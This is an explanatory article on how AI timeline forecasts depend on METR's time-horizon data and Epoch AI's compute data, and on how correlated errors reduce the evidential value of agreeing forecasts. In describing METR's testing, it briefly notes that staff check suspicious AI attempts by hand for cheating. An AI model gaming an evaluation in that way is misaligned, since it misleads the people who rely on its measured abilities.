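# How AI Timeline Forecasts Depend on a Few Shared Datasets

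## Timeline forecasts and the data behind them

An AI timeline forecast gives a date or a set of probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all the code at a leading AI company, doing all of that company's research, or outperforming people at every kind of work. Nobody can check a forecast until the date arrives, so readers tend to look at whether different forecasts agree.

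A great many AI forecasters get their data from two non-profit organisations, METR and Epoch AI, so their forecasts may not be independent evidence. Suppose a written scenario puts fully automated AI research in 2027, while a quantitative model and the traders on a prediction market both favour 2028. If all three forecasts were based on the same chart of AI progress, a mistake in the chart would have moved all three dates in the same direction. Together, the forecasts would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

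### The forms a forecast takes

A scenario is a story about the future with dates in it. In the best-known one, AI 2027, a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. A scenario can include numbers that people can later check against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write AI 2027, have since raised that figure.

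The same group's AI Futures Model is a quantitative model that takes numerical assumptions and returns a probability for each date at which two milestones might arrive. The first is the Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The later one is the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which AI can do all of a company's AI research without humans. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the model with several simpler extrapolations and concluded in November that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

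On a forecasting platform, many people answer the same question, and a written rule later determines who was right. Metaculus, one such platform, has had a question open since 2020 on when someone will first announce a general AI system. Prediction markets work similarly, but participants stake money. An expert survey asks many specialists the same questions at about the same time, as the research group AI Impacts did with 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

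### METR and the time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, tests the capabilities and safety of the newest AI models. Forecasters know it mostly for its time horizon measure, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

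To get this number, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. It gives each task to the AI six times, fits a curve relating the AI's success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes a human. An AI that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly warns against reading the time horizon as the length of time an AI can work alone. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On the tasks near that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time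 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people whom METR times also start each task with no knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is thus one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code well might need far less time. Most of the tasks are software work that a computer can grade. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors reported that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

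METR has changed its task suite twice. The first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded it to 228 tasks in TH1.1 and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The revision raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended work that calls for judgment. In one open-ended task, the models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

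Most forecasters care less about any single time horizon than about the doubling time, which is how long the time horizon takes to double. The estimate depends on the starting date as well as the dataset. Using TH1.1, with older results for the earliest models, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, a little under four doublings short of a working month (about 167 hours). Those doublings would take two years at 196 days each, or eleven months at 89 days each.

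### Epoch AI, compute and capability

Epoch AI, a research institute founded in 2021, collects data on AI's inputs and outputs. Its oldest and largest collection is a database of AI models, which now has more than 3,500 entries going back to 1950. Where it can, Epoch AI records each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

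Raw compute doesn't capture the fact that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Epoch's researchers also estimate this gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. If a company trains a model with five times last year's compute, and its new algorithms need only a third of the operations to match last year's model, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold. Forecast modelers like this measure because it lets them count more chips and better algorithms toward one total.

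Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, measure what AI models can do. A benchmark stops being informative once models get close to full marks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and since 2024 every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this problem by statistically combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that an old model and a new one can be compared even if they never took the same test. The highest score in early November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Unlike a time horizon, an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's score.

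Epoch AI also keeps a database of AI companies' revenue, funding, staff and computing power. Revenue is a rough sign of how useful customers find a company's products, and some forecasters now extrapolate it.

### Why there are so few sources

METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, and Epoch lets anyone reuse its figures with attribution. Forecasters can therefore use the existing data for free, while a rival dataset would be expensive to build.

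For METR, the cost is mostly other people's time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Thirty tasks of that length with three people on each would cost $720,000, before accounting for people who fail or give up. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, because an experienced programmer would have to set aside a month of work, and Lee doubts that METR could find many who would. Even in TH1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. According to the METR note, building tasks and timing people are both "super expensive", and the team did the least work that would give a robust enough result.

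Testing each new model takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff fit the model with suitable tools, run about a thousand attempts, and check suspicious ones by hand for cheating. METR does not get to every model, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody else was publishing a substitute that forecasters used as widely.

Secrecy makes Epoch's work difficult. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since they had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies. Still, training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and some companies clearly disclosed less than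 before. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published the training compute of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

When a company publishes no figure, Epoch AI estimates one from whatever is public, such as the hardware and the length of the training run. A second institute making its own estimates would be useful, but it would have to work from the same press releases and technical reports, so it would often make the same errors.

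### Three ways to depend on a dataset

A forecast can use a dataset as an input, as background to someone's judgment, or as the rule that settles a question. An error in the data causes a different problem in each case.

The original version of the AI Futures Model is an example of the first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that it used METR's time horizons to set the amount of effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Anyone who thinks METR's figures are wrong can test this dependence by substituting others and rerunning the model to see how far the date moves. The forecasters switched to TH1.1 when METR released it, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the switch among their reasons for expecting the milestone sooner.

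Background influence is harder to trace. A person who has seen METR's chart many times may give an earlier date in a survey without doing any calculation, and might not mention the chart if asked. This may be common. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson calls METR's analysis "load-bearing" for those who predict that AI is about to take off. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through METR's work. Neither remark measures the influence, and probably no one could measure it well.

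Forecasters sometimes write down how they got from the data to a forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, made a set of predictions that included the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts extrapolating the long-run trend to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, then raising the median guess to 24 because progress might recently have sped up. That increase of about four hours came from Cotra's judgment about how to read METR's data, so correcting the dataset would not show how to revise it.

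The same prediction also shows the third kind of dependence, because a METR measurement settles it. An error in that measurement can change who is judged right, and so whom readers trust next time, even if it had no effect on the forecaster's reasoning. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1. Cotra's median was 24 hours, so the suite then in use could not clearly show whether her forecast had come true. A settlement rule can also influence the forecast itself. Someone who knows that METR's number will decide the question has good reason to predict that number, including any errors in it, even where it differs from the ability the question was meant to track.

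Some forecasts depend on other people's forecasts as well as on shared data. In the August update, Kokotajlo needed a doubling time for the speedup that AI gives programmers. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.6 months. He chose five because, as Lifland and colleagues put it, he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the true figure was longer. To the extent that he deferred, his estimate repeated their judgment, including any mistakes in their reasoning, so treating it as independent would count that judgment twice.

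People who share data can still disagree about what it means. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland had built one model together and had the same METR measurements when they wrote that update. Their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

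## What agreement proves when forecasts share evidence

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave dates up to 26 months apart, yet a flaw in METR's measurements could have made all three too early. Forecasters can also agree closely without sharing an error, if each independently reached the right answer.

### Independence and agreement

Two forecasts are independent if, given the true answer, knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict the other's. Without the condition "given the true answer", no two competent people would count as independent. In *Belief Dependence*, a philosophical paper on how to count other people's opinions, Barnett considers two logic students who each get five-sixths of their answers right. On yes-or-no questions they will agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met, because both are usually right. To find out whether one depends on the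 other, a teacher would have to check whether the second student did unusually badly on the questions the first got wrong.

Forecasts can therefore be correlated even when their errors are not. Two good weather forecasters who never compare notes will both predict rain before most wet days, so their forecasts correlate strongly, but their mistakes may be unrelated. Similarly, if AI forecasters all switch to earlier dates within the same month, the shift alone doesn't show whether they are copying a flawed number or responding correctly to real progress.

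People often use the word "independence" loosely. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) complained that climate scientists frequently mention independence between their models but rarely define it, and proposed starting from the statistical definition.

### How many forecasts a group is worth

Suppose that n forecasters each predict a date, and that each forecast equals the true date plus an error. The errors are zero on average, each has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two of them have correlation r. The error of the average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n terms worth σ² each, one for every forecaster, and n(n − 1) terms worth rσ² each, one for every ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives

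variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With no correlation this is σ²/n, the familiar result that averaging more forecasts keeps reducing the error. With perfect correlation it is σ², and averaging achieves nothing. The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 have an effective number of 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

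| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Suppose each forecaster's typical error (the standard deviation) is two years. If their errors were independent, the average of ten forecasts would have a typical error of about 0.6 years. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would be 1.8 years, only slightly less than for a single forecast.

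A reader can't see this problem by looking at the forecasts. A correlation of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance comes from an error that all ten forecasters share, and only 20% from their individual errors. The shared error moves every date equally, so the dates can agree closely even when that error is large. Here they would scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.9 years, and the usual formula for independent samples would give the average a standard error of about 0.3 years, when the true figure is six times larger.

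Real forecasters differ in accuracy, and some pairs have more in common than others. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) treated the problem more generally, focusing on errors that jointly follow a normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and they derived upper bounds on the precision of the combined information. They also found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly.

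By the same mathematics, an independent forecast is unusually valuable. Adding one whose error is uncorrelated with theirs to the ten forecasts with an effective number of 1.2 would raise that number to 2.2, if the new forecast is as accurate as each of the others and the reader weights it properly. Ten more correlated forecasts would have raised it by less than 0.02. Even a rather poor independent forecast, with a typical error of four years instead of two, would add 0.25, slightly more than the second to tenth correlated forecasts added combined.

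### Reading one dataset five times

The formula for averages suits dates, and Bayes' rule gives the equivalent result for a claim that is either true or false. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and a dataset gives a "fast" reading with probability 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. A reader who starts with even odds and sees a "fast" reading should now assign fast progress a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%.

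Five forecasters then look up the dataset, and each announces that progress is fast. The probability that progress is fast is still 73%, and would be with a thousand forecasters, because once the dataset had given its reading, the announcements were certain to follow whether progress was fast or slow. A reader who takes the five forecasters for separate sources will multiply the odds by 0.8/0.3 five times and wrongly arrive at about 135 to 1, or 99%. A second dataset with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the probability to 88% if it also gave a "fast" reading.

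Forecasters sometimes misread data, so agreement among several of them helps a little. If each has a 10% chance of misreporting the data, a single announcement of fast progress justifies only a 69% probability that progress is fast. Five matching announcements make a misreading very unlikely and bring the probability back up to 73%, but further announcements don't raise it any more.

Dietrich and List (2004) proved a general version of this result in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They were responding to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem that if each juror is more likely than not to reach the correct verdict, and the jurors vote independently given the truth, then the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List thought this conclusion unrealistic. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene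 of a crime, for example, the hair would mislead a large jury just as it would a small one.

In their model, the facts of the case influence the votes only through the evidence. Each juror tries to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, and succeeds more than half the time. The votes are then independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

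As the jury grows, the majority becomes more likely to interpret the evidence correctly, but the probability that its verdict is true approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. In earlier models of dependent juries, where some jurors followed opinion leaders, dependence usually slowed the approach to certainty. In this model, it lowers the highest probability the jury can approach. If a court convicts only when it is at least 95% sure of guilt, and the evidence can make it no more than 73% sure, then even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction. In the dataset example, getting from 73% to 95% would require better data, with the chance of a false "fast" reading falling from 30% to about 4%.

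The model fits a courtroom better than forecasting. Jurors are forbidden to use outside evidence, but a forecaster who has studied METR's measurements may also have run a laboratory or watched AI tools succeed and fail at work. Such private knowledge can raise a group's accuracy above the model's limit. Dietrich and List's result applies to the part of a forecast that comes from the shared data.

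### Whether a second expert adds anything

Philosophers have argued over how far this reasoning applies to experts who depend on one another only in part. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked whether a layperson should side with the greater number of experts. The paper begins with an extreme case, a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no support if all four got it from the same source.

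Goldman extends the point to followers who sometimes think for themselves. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and Y agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. If Y follows X 80% of the time in either case, the two probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower can therefore disagree with the leader fairly often and still add no information, as long as the disagreements are unrelated to whether the claim is true.

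This description doesn't apply if Y reached the conclusion independently, as a second eyewitness or someone running a second experiment would. It also doesn't apply if Y started from X's reasons but examined them critically enough that Y would probably have noticed if they were wrong. Someone who reran the analysis on METR's published data would be doing the second. This could expose a mistake in the curve-fitting, but probably not a problem with how METR chose or timed its tasks.

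Goldman also rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion, made in correspondence, that a reader should presume experts independent until shown otherwise. He replied that the same third person or group very commonly influences people who work in the same field, even when they don't influence each other directly. A small group of reliable and largely independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger group that is neither reliable nor independent.

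Jennifer Lackey disagreed in 2013 with the widely held principle behind this, that a wholly dependent opinion adds no support. Barnett, who quotes and answers Lackey's argument, says the argument depends on what a dependent person does before agreeing. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. On Lackey's argument, Chad's agreement counts for something if he checked the answer first. If he checked only that Beth was good at logic, his agreement still gives an onlooker another reason to trust her. If he copied blindly, his irrationality is enough to make his opinion worthless. Lackey concludes that nobody needs a special rule about dependence.

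Checking someone else's work can provide a good part of the benefit of doing it again, provided the checker finds errors. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad starts from her answer, never spoils a correct one, and catches half of her mistakes. When the two agree, the probability that they are right is 10/11, or 91%, compared with 83% for Beth alone. If Chad had worked separately and been as reliable as Beth, the probability would have been 96% when they agreed.

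Barnett accepts that Chad's checking counts but still thinks a rule about dependence is necessary, and offers a case that Lackey's argument doesn't cover. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. One person, Dawn, uses head movements and is also right 90% of the time. Everyone is rational, and nobody ever misapplies either method. If the millions say that a particular chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should think male and female equally likely. The millions count as one opinion because anyone who knew one of their verdicts could have predicted the rest. This would be true even if each of them had discovered the method alone.

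Two forecasters who have never spoken, but who each decide to draw a straight line through METR's time horizons, are dependent in the same way as the chicken-sexers. Asking them whether they influenced one another would not reveal this dependence. Barnett's test would, because it measures how confidently someone could have predicted the second forecast from the first before seeing it.

The vetted-source case is harder, but Barnett's answer seems right. If an onlooker already knows that Chad investigated Beth and found her reliable, his copying her answer adds no evidence. His favourable assessment of her is the evidence, and it would be just as strong if he had missed the exam. Similarly, if a respected forecaster examines METR's methods and judges them sound, that judgment is evidence about the data, but the forecast that follows from the data isn't a second piece of evidence.

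Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle about non-independent opinions is not generally true, which affects how people should treat rumours. Still, neither Coady's objection nor Lackey's justifies counting five users of one dataset as five full sources.

### The case for sharing data

Forecasters still have good reason to use the best data available, even if others use it too, because anyone who consults a single forecast wants it to be accurate. Shared data becomes a problem only when someone combines several forecasts or treats their agreement as confirmation.

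Sharing a dataset can still be worthwhile. Suppose that without one, ten forecasters would each have a typical error of four years, and that their errors would be independent. Their average would have a typical error of about 1.3 years. If a shared dataset halved their individual errors to two years but raised the correlation between those errors to 0.8, each forecaster would be more accurate, but the typical error of the average would grow to 1.8 years. If the dataset instead cut individual errors to one year, with the same correlation, the average would also improve, with a typical error of 0.9 years.

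This comparison understates the error in the average of the forecasters without data, because their individual errors would hardly be independent. They would read the same news, use the same chatbots and hear the same arguments at conferences. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.3, the average of the ten would be off by about 2.4 years, and the common dataset that halved individual errors would improve the average after all. Whether sharing a dataset harms the average depends on how good the dataset is and on what people would have relied on instead.

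According to the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people predict 2028, 2030 and 2035, and the true date is 2032. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, which average 9.67. Their forecasts have a mean of 2031 and a variance of 8.67. The difference is 1, which is the square of the group's one-year error. Sharing information usually lowers both the individual errors and the variance, so the group's average becomes more accurate only if the average squared error falls by more than the variance does.

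### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, observed this trade-off in a laboratory. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders the police registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. For two of the questions, the students saw no one else's answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw every individual estimate. The students earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

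In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, when students worked alone, their estimates stayed about as far apart as they had been at the start. When they could see other people's estimates, their own converged, but the group's overall error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. On a score that is 6 when half the estimates lie on either side of the true value and 0 when the true value lies outside them all, seeing other people's answers lowered the result by about one point. The students nonetheless became more confident, so someone asking such a group for advice would have found more agreement and confidence but no significant gain in collective accuracy.

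The experiment's setting limits what it can show about forecasting. The students saw only numbers and had no new facts to exchange. Their first estimates were also so skewed that the ordinary average performed badly. For the murders, the average was 838, while the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues found a wise crowd only by using the geometric mean, which was 174.

Farrell (2011) read the result more favourably in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objecting that the individuals had gained. The diversity theorem implies that they had, because if diversity fell while the group's error stayed about the same, the average member's error must have fallen. In reply, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) warned of "a collective tunnel vision". The two positions are compatible, since looking at others' answers helped students improve their own but gave an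 outsider who wanted to pool the answers reason to wish that nobody had looked.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes a literature in which social influence sometimes improves estimates substantially and sometimes produces bias and herding. Outside the laboratory, Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked with Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings, on experiments that hid information from randomly selected users and for randomly selected stocks. Forecasts made without that information produced a more accurate consensus. Da and Huang report that this result persuaded Estimize to switch to a "blind" platform in November 2015. Forecasting earnings is closer to forecasting AI than guessing crime statistics is, though earnings forecasters learn the right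 answer within months and can correct their habits.

### Correcting for what everyone knows

If the shared information can't be hidden, an analyst can try to remove its excess weight afterwards. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed asking each person for their own estimate and for their prediction of the average of everyone else's estimates. The second answer lets the analyst separate what people know in common from what they know privately.

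Suppose many forecasters have seen a public estimate that a milestone is two years away. Each also has a private estimate, and these vary but average eight years, the true figure. If everyone gives the public and private estimates equal weight, the average forecast is five years. This is too low because the public estimate is part of every forecast, so averaging the forecasts doesn't reduce its effect.

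Next, each forecaster predicts the others' average. Forecasters know that the others saw the public estimate, but they don't know the others' private clues, and their best guess at those is their own forecast. Their predictions therefore average 3.5 years, halfway between two and five. The actual average forecast is 1.5 years higher than they predicted, so the private clues must point to a later date. Palley and Soll's method, which they call pivoting, moves the estimate in that direction. The simplest version, minimal pivoting, adds the 1.5-year gap to the average forecast, giving 6.5 years. An analyst who knew exactly how much weight people gave to the public estimate could move the estimate all the way to eight years.

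Palley's doctoral dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, reports three experiments. One controlled what information people shared and what they held privately, and the other two used real-world forecasts. Overall, minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the simple average, but the gain varied. Palley and Soll found that when people estimated how often a biased coin would come up heads, the method helped most if the coin was nearly fair and least if it almost always landed on the same side. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, later proposed a more aggressive correction that builds on minimal pivoting.

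Pivoting needs private information. If the forecasters had known only the public estimate, they would all have said two years and predicted that everyone else would too. The gap would have been zero, so the method would not have corrected the wrong answer. Pivoting can restore the influence of private knowledge that the shared data has outweighed, but it can't detect an error in that data that no forecaster has private reason to suspect.

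### How many climate models there are

Climate science has gone furthest in measuring an effective number for a real set of forecasts. Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have often averaged the projections of about two dozen climate models from laboratories around the world. The laboratories borrow code from each other, use similar numerical methods and sometimes submit two versions of the same model. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) asked how many independent models the collection was equivalent to.

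They compared 24 models' simulations of the climate between 1979 and 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, temperature and cloud cover. This gave them a map of each model's errors. The effective number of models would have been one if all the maps had been identical, and 24 if they had been uncorrelated. The maps had a lot in common. For rainfall, the correlation between a model's errors and the average error of all the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

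Pennell and Reichler first removed this common pattern. The 24 models were then equivalent to about 9 independent models by one method and about 7.5 by another. Adding another model would have increased the information by 1% to 1.5%, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent. When the researchers left the common pattern in, the second method gave only three to four. This lower figure is more relevant to whether all the models could be wrong together, because removing the common pattern removes the error they share.

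Their second method also gives a higher effective number than the formula for averages used in the table above, because it depends on the squares of the correlations, and squaring a number below one makes it smaller. For ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, it would give about 1.5 instead of 1.2. If every pair of climate models had been equally correlated, a result of three to four would imply a correlation of about 0.5, and the 24 models, when averaged, would have been equivalent to about two independent ones. The estimate also depended heavily on what the models were simulating. Even with the common pattern removed, it ranged from about 3 to about 15 across the 35 quantities, so a set of forecasts may have no single effective number for every question.

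Some of the overlap had an obvious source, since the pairs of models with the most similar errors came from the same laboratory or shared code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature or rainfall was, then compared the groups with the models' known histories. Models from the same institution resembled each other strongly, as did successive versions of one model and models built around the same simulation of the atmosphere. But shared origins didn't explain all of the overlap, because Pennell and Reichler found similarities across the whole collection, including between models from different laboratories.

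Climate scientists could make these calculations because they had two decades of observations to compare the models with. Most of the milestones in AI timeline forecasts are still in the future, so nobody can yet measure the forecasts' errors or how they correlate. A forecast's inputs are easier to examine, and Masson and Knutti's results give some reason to think that forecasts with common ancestors will behave alike. But two forecasts with no visible common ancestor may still share an error, as the climate models did.

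## Which datasets enter which scenarios and models

AI forecasters usually publish their inputs, so readers can trace where the numbers came from. The main quantitative models fall into two groups. Older models start from estimates of how much computation a human brain does, and newer ones start from METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 builds on models from both groups.

### From the brain to GATE

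Models in the older family estimate how much compute it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can, and predict that it will arrive when companies can afford that much. Early versions based this estimate on the brain's operations per second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

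Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Cotra also estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, and expressed this progress as growth in effective compute. The report's median date for transformative AI was 2050. Epoch AI did not yet exist, so errors in its data can't have affected the report.

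Later modelers replaced much of Cotra's forecast but kept the estimate of the training requirement. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) used Cotra's full probability distribution for that requirement. In Davidson's model, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software quality, operations per dollar, and dollars spent. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, which makes all three grow faster. The model's median date for AGI was 2043, while Davidson put the median for Cotra's framework at 2053. Because both models used the same training requirement, the ten-year difference came from Davidson's higher assumed spending and from AI's help with research.

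Davidson had to guess how much harder full automation would be than partial automation. His best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do 20% of them, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

Epoch AI's staff wrote the code for Davidson's model and later built their own, *GATE* (2025). Both models simulate an economy whose growth pays for more AI. Davidson assumed a rate at which investment would rise, while GATE calculates how much investment would be best for consumers over time. GATE takes its default training requirement of about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, and the range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹, from Cotra. It starts from Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ operations for Google's Gemini Ultra, which was based on the hardware and benchmark scores. The modelers based the diminishing returns to software research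 partly on data about Stockfish, a chess program, because the records for it were unusually good.

With these defaults, effective compute has to grow about 60 billion-fold before AI can do every task. If Epoch's figure for Gemini Ultra were wrong by a factor of two, the required growth would be 30 billion-fold or 120 billion-fold. Under Cotra's range, it could be anywhere from 20 million-fold to 2 quadrillion-fold. An error in Epoch's growth rates would be more serious than one in its starting point because it compounds every year, but the number Epoch took from Cotra is still the least certain in the calculation.

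Davidson's median requirement of 10³⁶ operations and GATE's 3 × 10³⁶ both come from Cotra, so their similarity is not independent support for the estimate. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* is a better check because Epoch derived its training requirement separately, although the model has a structure similar to Cotra's, with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

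### The two methods behind AI 2027

The newer family also draws partly on Cotra's work. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of an AI's "horizon" to Cotra's 2020 report, where it meant roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. METR later redefined the term and, more importantly, measured the horizon.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used those measurements within weeks of their publication. It accompanied the AI 2027 scenario and estimated in two ways when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task a company's best engineer could do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

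The first method extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR found could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The growth rate also draws on METR's paper. The time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the faster figure was based on few models. On another coding benchmark in the same paper, the doubling time was 2.5 months. After weighing these figures, Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

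They then had to guess how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was about a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months might be enough on real projects, but that the equivalent on METR's scale could be far longer because METR's tasks were much tidier than real work. They also had to guess whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In those cases, the model made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before.

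These choices can move the forecast by years. Going from 15 minutes of work to a month and a half, about 250 hours, takes ten doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take 45 months, from March 2025 to the end of 2028. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, they take 29 months and end in August 2027. At METR's long-run rate of seven months per doubling, they would end in 2031. Lifland's threshold of ten years of work requires about 16 doublings, which take 73 months at a steady pace and 37 if they speed up. The full simulation also included AI accelerating its own development, which brought the dates forward. Both forecasters' medians fell in 2027.

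The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also had human experts attempt for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores on five of the seven tasks. The curve reached the level of a very good human expert in 2026. They then listed seven gaps between doing well on RE-Bench and doing a company's real coding work, and estimated how many months of progress each would take to close.

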